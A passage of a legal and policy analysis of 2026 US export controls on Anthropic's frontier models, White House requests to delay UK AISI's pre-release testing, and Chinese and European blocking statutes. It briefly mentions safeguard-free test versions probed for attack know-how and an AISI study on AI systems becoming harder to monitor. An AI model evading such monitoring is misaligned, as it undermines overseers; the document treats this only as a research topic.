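Lutnick also relied on a rule against diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the government some factual basis for fearing such diversion. But the letter applied to foreigners everywhere, including Canadians and Britons. The government's best answer is that Anthropic could not tell where its users came from, so a ban on Chinese and Russian users alone would have been easy to evade. That makes sense for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for, but much less for Mythos 5, which Anthropic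 had given only to partners it had chosen. It hardly applies to AISI, a government body that both Anthropic and Washington knew well.

The other legal basis was a power in the 2018 Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. This power fits a worldwide ban better than the military intelligence rule does because it isn't tied to a list of hostile countries. But the government still has to show that access to a model is an export.

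Commerce could have tried other laws, but a Harvard Law Review essay doubts that they would have worked better. For example, the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the president from using the law behind those sanctions to restrict "informational materials", and a model's written answers arguably qualify. The export regulations have a similar exception for widely distributed software, and the essay considers it a plausible defence for Anthropic. The exception fits a downloadable model better than Fable 5, because the vast numbers of people who could use Fable 5 could not copy it.

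### One company, one private letter

Just Security's analysis, published before the text of the letter was public, objects that private orders leave the industry and the public without knowing what the threat is or what a developer must do to remove it. It asks Commerce to publish guidance on both, and on whether other companies' models have the same weakness. Without it, OpenAI or Google could not know whether a flaw like Fable 5's would get their next model shut down too.

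In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House pointed out that the 2018 Act requires public notice and consultation between agencies before the government identifies an emerging technology to control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

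At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters do not require one (S&P Global, 2026). That may be right for a letter based only on the military intelligence rule, but it does not explain how Commerce could also use its emerging-technology power without the steps Congress required, unless interim controls are exempt from them. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly called the White House, but Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

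There is a real case for acting privately and fast, because a public notice about a weakness in a model's safeguards would help attackers find it, and a rule that takes months to write might come too late to prevent damage. But urgency doesn't explain why the government published no standard once the emergency had passed. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He pointed to the president's June executive order, which invites developers to show the government new models before release, and said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't show them. Companies now have a reason to consult the government before they show a model to anyone abroad, even when no licence requirement applies.

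No court has decided whether the letter was lawful. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and also used the "informational materials" argument. Legion dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the controls, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). Anthropic negotiated instead of suing over the letter, and had its models back in less than three weeks. A developer in the same position would probably do the same, so the legal question could stay open for a long time.

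### A tester in London

Suppose a British civil servant working for AISI in London is testing an unreleased model on an American developer's servers. The developer has received no is-informed letter, and BIS enforces no control-list entry that covers the model.

Under BIS's published opinions on remote software, a developer exports nothing by letting a state tester in London send prompts to its model. Some of the model's replies may be exports, however. The tester has a version with its safeguards removed, and her job is to find out whether it can explain how to attack a power grid or grow a pathogen. A detailed answer may be information necessary for making or using something on the control list, in which case the developer has arguably sent controlled technology to London. Rozenshtein's argument therefore fits a state tester better than an ordinary customer, whose dangerous requests the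 filters usually block. Whether the developer needs a licence would depend on the item, the destination and any licence exception that applied. If the developer received a letter like the one of 12 June, it would have to stop her testing at once. It could challenge the letter's legality in court, but it would risk criminal penalties if it let her continue in the meantime.

Next, the developer emails her a report on its own tests of the model. This time the developer has plainly sent something out of the United States, so the question is whether the report contains technology. Export law does not plausibly cover a table of pass rates, because nobody needs one to build or use anything. A report that includes a working exploit, or a detailed account of how the developer trained the model, is much closer to being covered. The June letter would probably not have changed this, since it controlled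 two models, not information about them. On a plain reading, Anthropic could have sent AISI a report about Mythos 5 on 13 June but could not have let AISI ask the model a question. If the civil servant forwards a report containing controlled technology to colleagues in Paris, she re-exports it, and the American rules still apply.

Finally, she inspects the model's internals. If the developer sends a copy of the weights to London, that is an ordinary export. If she flies to San Francisco and works with the weights or source code there, the developer has probably made a deemed export to Britain. But a tester would more often study activations from London through a remote interface, and the law is least clear about this case. She would learn little from a few activations about how the developer built the model, but a large collection might reveal much of its design. Under the 2016 rule, whether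 this access is an export should depend on how much of the underlying technology she actually learns. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review discuss weights but not activations.

A developer could probably export even a full copy of a model's weights to Britain without a licence under the rules BIS now enforces. BIS could change that by sending one letter, and it would not have to tell AISI.

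## Asking developers to let the home government test first

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI. This was a case of prior home review, in which a government asks or requires developers to let it test a model before any foreign authority does. The request did not rest on a Commerce Department letter or any other legal order.

In the American version, no statute forbids developers from sharing, and the foreign tester may still see everything it would have seen otherwise, but later. A three-day delay for the home government's review may make little difference, but a review that ends on the day the model goes on sale may leave the foreign tester no time to test before release.

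### The June order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models cross that threshold.

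Officials also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the federal government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

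The word "other" means that the federal government gets access first. If AISI is a trusted partner, the order calls for the developer to show it the model only after the US government has seen it. But the partners are meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, a role that suits a power company or a bank better than a foreign testing laboratory. If AISI is not a partner, the order doesn't cover it.

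The order does not mention foreign governments or ask developers to keep a model from everyone else during the 30 days. That period is only the maximum length of the government's early access. A developer that gave a model to the US and UK governments at the same time would arguably comply with the published text. The request that OpenAI and Anthropic received in September therefore went further than anything the president had signed in public.

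The order also says that it does not create any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and that the courts would have quickly blocked an attempt.

The length of the US review affects how much time AISI has to test a model before release. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 November and plans to give it to partners on 1 December. If US agencies use all 30 days and AISI has to wait for them, AISI receives the model on the same day as the partners and has no time to test it before release unless the developer postpones the launch. If AISI then wanted the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice, the developer would have to hold the model for about two months in total. If the agencies finished in five days, AISI would have more than three weeks without delaying the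 launch.

### Government approval of partners

Officials began asking for more than early access before the framework existed. In June, the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved users, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios described this request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

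OpenAI complied with a limited launch on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch and was changing it at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

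Later that month CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that government approval would become routine. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI had done the same for Daybreak, its equivalent programme. According to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the government would now have to approve both membership lists through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

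A White House official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI ..." and that companies take part voluntarily. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* has a fuller version of the reply, in which the official said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. That was legally correct, since nothing in the June order lets officials block a release. But it is hard to reconcile with the release of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had changed both its timing and scope at officials' request within the previous month.

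The order sets up a clearinghouse only to coordinate finding and patching software flaws. The choice of partners falls under the separate voluntary framework, in which developers "collaborate" with the government. If CNBC's sources were right, officials had made that joint choice subject to the clearinghouse's approval.

Government approval of partners matters to foreign authorities because some of them get access as partners. *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying in July that the Commission still hoped to get Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anthropic planned to extend the programme to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Once Washington has to approve the list of partners, it can keep a foreign agency off it without having to mention oversight.

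### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework around the deadline, at the start of August, and chose not to publish it. Legislators and others had expected to see it because the president had classified the hacking tests and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that officials were not going to broadcast things to everyone just because they were unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

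On 4 August White House staff went through the framework's text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The staff did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so a month later the companies that were supposed to follow the framework were essentially relying on memory, Axios reported.

The publicly known details come from people who attended or heard about the meeting. According to Axios, the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, and it defines neither phrase. Officials from several agencies review the models together. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials encouraged the companies to hand over models as close to release as possible, not early versions.

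Those last two conditions create difficulties for foreign testers, even though neither mentions them. If a company has to restrict its own engineers during the review, it will struggle to justify letting a team in London work on the same model. And if the US review comes at the very end of development, testers who have to wait for it will have little time left.

Nobody outside the process knows whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House and the EU declined to comment on the question, and that the British government did not respond to several requests. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, had told Axios in July that strategic partners should be part of the process, so that they would apply similar standards instead of having controls imposed on them.

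In September, companies still didn't know how to approach the government or who would review their models. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". A developer in that position can't reliably tell a British or European official what it has promised Washington.

On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for a public framework and an explanation of how the government would classify models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to release the framework.

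### Britain loses and regains access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but only for approved members of Project Glasswing. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to give AISI the model beforehand, although it had given access to similar American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried that American companies were turning protectionist. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before, ahead of its public release.

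AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap in a letter that month to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear, when it released Mythos 5.1, that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the passage. He added that AISI could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", implying that the institute can miss an individual model and still follow the field's progress. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had already complained on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet the committee (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

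De Zoete did not blame Washington, and apparently Anthropic didn't either. But the company said it was working with the US government to widen access to the model gradually, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news article. This suggests that Anthropic needed someone's agreement to widen access.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give their newest models to AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) interprets the request as covering the models launched that week. Politico cited two anonymous sources, one a senior administration official. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, the official said the White House wanted to review new models and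 secure American systems before the companies shared the models with US partners.

A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House responded immediately. Publicly, the British government said only that AISI was still working closely with the US government and the companies. The timing was bad for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations in New York proposing a leading role for AISI in AI safety, Business Standard reported.

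Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the UK had worked with Washington and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited talks at the UN and a gathering of AI developers King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it. Bloomberg also described the change as a reversal in a story on NDTV Profit.

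"Retain" and "reverse" describe different events. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, as The Indian Express noted, and having denied a loss, they could not easily announce that access had been restored. The reporting supports "reverse", because a senior American official and a British official separately described the request. But nobody has published when the White House made the request or when testing resumed. The dispute was public for the 17 days between Bloomberg's confirmation and Narayan's speech, but AISI may have waited for more or less time than that.

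### Was it already the policy?

The senior American official told Politico that the White House had made the request because these were American companies and this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

GPT-6 Astra is a counterexample. OpenAI released it in early September, after the White House had completed the framework, and it was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. That made it a strong candidate for review, but AISI still tested it before its public release. AISI also had access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, the model that the White House held back that month, lists weaknesses that AISI found.

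The official's claim could still be true if the policy concerned only the order of testing. US agencies could have tested Astra first and finished early enough for AISI to test it before the launch. AISI would then have noticed little effect. No one has said whether this happened.

Mythos 5.1 does not fit that reading well. Under the June order, the government reviews a model before the developer gives it to trusted partners. American partners had Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so the US review should have been over by then. AISI still did not have the model, so it was waiting for something else. The official's second reason may explain the delay. If Washington also wanted time to secure American systems, AISI would have had to keep waiting after the tests ended. Anthropic might also have had its own reasons for an American-only launch, though it has given none.

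The British account suggests that US policy changed. Bloomberg also described the request as a change, and British officials are unlikely to have lobbied against a practice that had already been in place for months. The most plausible explanation is that US agencies had expected to see every new model early, and that some time between the Astra tests and 24 September officials began asking companies to keep new models from AISI until the agencies had finished testing. The official's statement is right about early American access but wrong about what AISI had been allowed to see.

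### What AISI has tested since October

Neither government has published the terms of the October arrangement. Bloomberg described it as now letting Britain evaluate models before release without prior White House approval, which would mean that US review no longer comes first. Narayan did not say that, and his words are equally consistent with an arrangement in which US agencies still go first but finish sooner. The only published figure for the length of a review is the 30-day limit in the June order, which covers the US government's access, not how long a foreign tester must wait.

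Narayan named only one model, Gemini 4 Argon. That is little evidence of whether the White House had withdrawn its request, because Google makes Gemini and the September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The government did not list the other models AISI was testing, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 or the two smaller GPT-6 models.

Better evidence came on 2 December, when AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its pre-deployment testing of models. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, AISI had tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards off. It had also tested GPT-6 Astra and a newer model that it called DERWENT, whose developer it did not disclose.

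So AISI again had early access to the model line Anthropic had withheld in September, and in the unprotected form that testers most want. The study doesn't show whether US agencies tested Mythos 5.2 first, or how long AISI had it.

DERWENT shows how much secrecy the arrangement involves. If the developer asked AISI to hide its name, outsiders cannot tell from AISI's publications which companies still share models and which have stopped. They might then not notice if a company withheld a future model on request.

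The October announcement concerned Britain alone. The Telegraph reportedly said AISI had won preferential access, and no official has said that testers in the EU, Japan or Australia can expect the same. When asked how long the British arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

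### Why a request can bind

A developer that receives a request from the White House has to weigh what it would lose by complying against what it could lose by refusing.

When OpenAI or Anthropic keeps a model from AISI for a few weeks, it loses some free testing and annoys the British government, which can't penalise it. The US government can stop the foreign sales of a company that refuses the White House, as the June export-control letter showed. Axios pointed out in July that Commerce kept the power to cut off access again after it lifted the controls. Campus Technology lists other forms of leverage: federal purchasing, research funding, classified work and access to critical infrastructure programmes.

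Officials need not mention any of this when they make a request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every future model, which makes the framework voluntary in name only. Writers on the right reached much the same view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, says the June order was really establishing an involuntary system of preapproval, and cites the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. A person familiar with the talks gave a milder description in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), saying the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

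An informal request is also harder to fight than an unlawful order, because a company that has agreed to a request has no order to ask a court to strike down, and officials can reply that it acted voluntarily. The June order's promise not to create a licensing system doesn't help much, because its final section bars anyone from enforcing any part of the order in court. Just Security may be right that judges would quickly stop a formal permit system, but the administration hasn't needed one.

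### Did the companies simply agree?

There is evidence for the contrary view, that the companies cooperated because they thought early government testing was a good idea. OpenAI and Anthropic made their testing agreements with the US government in 2024, well before any of these threats, and an official spokesperson described the agreements in May as ongoing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios also reported that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before the June letter, so fear of the same treatment can't explain why that work began.

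The companies also had some say in the framework. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, and that the White House accepted their request to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology notes that no participant has publicly described a final agreement. Large companies may benefit from a review that smaller competitors find hard to navigate.

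But when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, it said that it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default and that complying was the best way to reach wider release, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Altman told staff much the same in a memo. This shows that OpenAI would have launched differently if officials had said nothing, but it doesn't prove coercion, since companies often accept terms they dislike to get a deal.

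More importantly, almost all the evidence of agreement concerns giving models to the US government. A company can be happy to do that and still see no reason to withhold them from Britain, and for years OpenAI and Anthropic had shown unreleased models to both governments. Anthropic may have preferred to start at home, since it launched Mythos 5.1 only in America more than three weeks before the request became public. OpenAI is the clearer case because it let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release at the start of September, and neither the company nor anyone else has suggested that it had its own reason for holding back the next models three weeks later.

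## Requiring permission to give information to foreign authorities

The White House kept new models from AISI in September 2026 through private requests, but other governments have put limits on sharing into published law. Blocking statutes forbid people or companies to give information to foreign authorities, or to obey certain foreign laws, without permission. The EU's 1996 statute, for example, bars European companies from obeying certain American sanctions. The statutes that matter most for checking AI models are those that restrict sharing information, and China has the broadest set.

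### France and Switzerland

France passed its law in 1968 to stop American investigators from obtaining shipping documents, and widened it in 1980. The law now bars French citizens, residents and companies from giving a foreign public authority economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information if this could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. It also bars anyone, French or foreign, from requesting or handing over information of these kinds as evidence for foreign court or administrative proceedings, unless a treaty or another law allows it. An offender risks six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company.

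The usual lawful route is a treaty, the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, under which a foreign court asks the French authorities to collect the evidence for it. A company that receives a foreign demand must also report it to the government. Since 2022 SISSE, a state office for economic security, has told companies within a month whether the law covers the demand.

The rule on public authorities could apply to disclosures to a state tester. It would bar the French developer Mistral from giving CAISI a technical account of an unreleased model only if the disclosure could harm France. The law has been a weak deterrent. The one well-known conviction dates from 2007, when France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had sought information for an American lawsuit. In 2019 Raphaël Gauvain, a member of parliament, recommended much higher fines in a report to the prime minister because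 foreign authorities did not take the law seriously.

Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it a crime to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil, such as taking evidence, without authorisation. The penalty is up to three years in prison, or more in serious cases. The responsible federal department can authorise the act, and the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, decides politically important cases. If staff of the European AI Office went to Google's engineering office in Zurich to question its engineers for an investigation, they would need authorisation, and so would a private auditor sent in their place. Article 271 would not normally apply if the engineers travelled to Brussels and answered the same questions there.

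### Two Chinese data laws

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021, bars anyone from giving data kept in China to "foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies" without prior approval from the Chinese authorities (translation by the American law firm Gibson Dunn, 2021). The practice guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (Chen, 2025) lists the article under the heading "Blocking Statutes". Unlike the French rule on public authorities, Article 36 applies even if the disclosure would do no harm.

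The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so Article 36 covers a developer's test results, incident logs and model weights if they are on servers in China.

Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, points out that legislators dropped a condition that had limited an earlier draft to data a foreign agency had asked for. Under the final text, a company that volunteers information needs approval too. Developers often begin with a voluntary briefing, as Anthropic did when it told the European Commission about Mythos in April 2026. If the Commission counts as an enforcement body, a Chinese company would need its government's approval before doing the same.

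Breaches bring warnings and fines that start at 100,000 yuan, according to Global Law Office, and can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000), according to Clifford Chance (2021). In serious cases, officials can also suspend the business or revoke its licences, which a large developer would fear more than the fine.

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has a similar rule for information about individuals. Article 41, as given in Prighter's *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information*, states that Chinese authorities will handle foreign requests under treaties or on "the principle of equality and reciprocity". A company may not hand over personal information stored in China without the authorities' approval. The law's maximum fine is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, according to Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD.

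Unlike most test scores, users' conversations contain personal information. A regulator investigating how people misused a chatbot, or why it gave someone dangerous advice, would probably want to see those conversations.

### Who approves, and who counts as an enforcement body

Gibson Dunn notes that the Data Security Law does not name the "competent authority" that grants approval. For a foreign court's request in a civil case, the Ministry of Justice is the obvious candidate, because it is China's central authority under the Hague Evidence Convention. A request about an AI model would probably also involve the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates chatbots, but a developer would have to ask to be sure.

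The law doesn't define "judicial or law enforcement bodies" either. In English, "law enforcement" suggests police and prosecutors, but the Chinese word, *zhifa*, also covers agencies that apply administrative rules, such as tax and market regulators. Clifford Chance's translation, "judicial or enforcement authorities", is closer to the Chinese. Global Law Office says that even some financial filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a civil regulator, need approval.

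On that reading, the European AI Office is almost certainly covered, since it can demand documents and impose fines. A Chinese developer that received a formal request for information under the AI Act would need its government's approval to answer using files stored in China. The Act offers a partial way round this, because a developer from outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation for the AI Office. That copy is already outside China when the Office asks for it. But officials in Beijing might see this as evading Article 36, and the documentation would not contain everything an investigator wants.

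No published ruling or official guidance appears to settle whether a Chinese developer needs approval to share information with foreign testers it works with voluntarily, such as AISI and CAISI. AISI can't compel or punish anyone, so it doesn't enforce law in the ordinary sense, and on that reading a developer could send it test results without approval. A cautious company lawyer might still hesitate, because AISI employs people from the intelligence services and belongs to a government that does enforce law. CAISI might raise similar doubts because it is part of the US Commerce Department, which has imposed many export controls on Chinese companies and investigates breaches of them.

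Article 36 does not cover private auditors unless they are collecting information for a regulator. A company still needs a security assessment before it sends "important data" to anyone abroad, including private auditors. Chinese regulators use that term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

### Orders against a particular investigation

In April 2026 China gained a faster way to stop companies from cooperating with foreign authorities, when the premier, Li Qiang, signed regulations against what the government considers improper uses of a foreign country's law outside that country. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* (2026) includes a full translation. The justice ministry, with other departments, decides whether a foreign measure is improper by considering whether it breaks international law,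 whether the conduct has a real connection with the foreign country, and whether China's interests suffer. Once the ministry announces that a measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help with it.

A Chinese company that must comply in "special circumstances" can apply for an exemption, stating its reasons and how much it wants to disclose. Officials can inspect companies they suspect of helping. If a company defies a prohibition order, officials can fine it, bar it from public procurement and restrict its trade and data transfers.

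The regulations also let officials refuse visas to foreigners who promote or take part in an improper measure, freeze their assets in China and forbid Chinese companies to give them data. A European auditing firm that helped the AI Office examine a Chinese developer could lose its business in China.

The ministry first used the regulations on 15 May, against an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, which makes security scanners. AsiaOne's *China orders entities not to comply with EU probe into Nuctech* quotes the ministry's complaint that the EU was demanding "extensive and non-essential information" from inside China. The Commission replied that its requests were standard and that its rules did not distinguish by nationality. In August the ministry issued a similar order about the online retailer JD.com, which was trying to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy. A spokesperson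 threatened countermeasures if the EU persisted, according to Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026).

Neither case concerned AI, but a request for information under the AI Act would look much the same to the ministry, since a European regulator would again be asking a Chinese company for internal documents. The ministry acted about five months after the EU opened the Nuctech investigation in December and about three months after the EU opened the JD.com one in May. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2026) warns that several key terms are undefined and that nobody knows how officials will enforce the rules.

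### State secrets and espionage

A company dealing with a foreign court or police force can tell that Article 36 applies, but it is much harder to tell when the secrecy laws do. China's law on state secrets covers science and technology as well as defence, and officials can classify information that a company considers its own. A revision in force since May 2024 also protects "work secrets", meaning official information that is not a state secret but would cause harm if leaked.

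China's Counter-Espionage Law is wider still. Until China amended it in 2023, it concentrated on state secrets and intelligence. Espionage now includes illegally providing other documents and data "related to national security and interests" to foreign organisations, even ones with no link to a spy agency. The law doesn't define national interests. Under the Criminal Law, a person who illegally gives state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation can go to prison for five to ten years, or for life in the worst cases.

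Material about AI could easily fall within these laws. If a developer found that its model could hack into power stations, Chinese officials might well treat a report of this as bearing on national security, especially if the tests had used Chinese systems. A company can seek approval by asking the secrecy authorities about a particular document, but this tells them that it is considering sending the document abroad.

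### Researchers told to stay at home

The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that they would reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the US might have an executive arrested to gain leverage over China. Many in China believe this happened to Meng Wanzhou of the telecoms company Huawei, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at American request. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned.

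This was guidance, not a legal ban, and the report relied on unnamed sources. As with the American requests of 2026, companies had no published rule to read or challenge. The guidance probably has little effect on foreign testers, who seldom need a Chinese engineer's help to study a downloadable model. But testers often learn from informal conversations which problems a developer worries about, and engineers who have to account for those conversations to officials will say less.

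### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world within days of its release in January 2025. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. The two Chinese companies behind the service answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found the reply wholly inadequate and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

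South Korea's privacy regulator sent DeepSeek questions in the same week. In that case the company appointed a representative in Korea, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads of its app in mid-February. In April the regulator announced that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts, without the users' consent, to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek said it had done so to improve the service and had since stopped. Downloads resumed later that month.

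Chinese law was the same in both cases, so it can't explain why DeepSeek cooperated with one regulator and not the other. In Italy the company disputed the regulator's authority and, as far as its public position shows, never cited a Chinese rule against answering, so its refusal looks like a choice. DeepSeek could evidently deal with an Italian regulator when it wanted to. Italy's competition authority later opened a separate case because the company did not warn users clearly enough about false answers, and closed it after DeepSeek promised better warnings.

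The Korean case shows that a Chinese developer can answer a foreign regulator's detailed questions, but not whether it needed permission to do so. DeepSeek may have obtained approval privately, or its lawyers may have decided that a description of how it handled data was not personal information. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government has said which.

### Testing before release

There is no public evidence that any Chinese developer has given a foreign government's testers access to a model before release. AISI and CAISI have tested Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and several from DeepSeek, but testers can download such models and run them without the developer's help.

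Chinese law may not be the reason that no foreign institute has announced an agreement with a Chinese developer like those with OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether any institute has asked for one, and a developer that publishes its weights gains less from a private test. In May 2024 the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, under which companies share sensitive information with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. There is no known case of the Chinese government refusing or delaying a proposed test.

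### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. China has revised the list regularly since 2001. It added algorithms in 2020 after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

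The draft would prohibit six AI technologies outright and require a licence for 17 others, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The prohibited technologies include AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category of data in Chinese law.

The most important restricted item is the core technology of large models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model is covered if it passes any one of three thresholds:

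- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage, safety or training efficiency

The developer of such a model would need a licence to export its weights, source code, architecture, or methods for training and running it efficiently. ChinaTalk found that by 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold and only four, including Kimi K3, had reached the second. The ranking test could cover many more models, because the draft accepts results from "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations without naming them. A favourable score from a foreign tester could therefore help bring a Chinese model under the licence requirement.

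The exemptions are broad. In answers to reporters published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), the commerce ministry said the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company that lets foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface (API) does not export the technology. Technology that is already public, through an open release or a scientific paper, would fall outside the controls. New open releases would still need a licence, but the ministry promised to grant it automatically, more or less on filing. Joint research that uses foreign resources would also qualify for automatic licences, as would deployment on a company's own cloud servers abroad.

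Most of this was not yet law in early December. Public comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. One part took effect immediately. Until the ministries publish the final list, companies must register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad, including by licensing model weights to a foreign user. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says it is still unsettled which activities companies must register.

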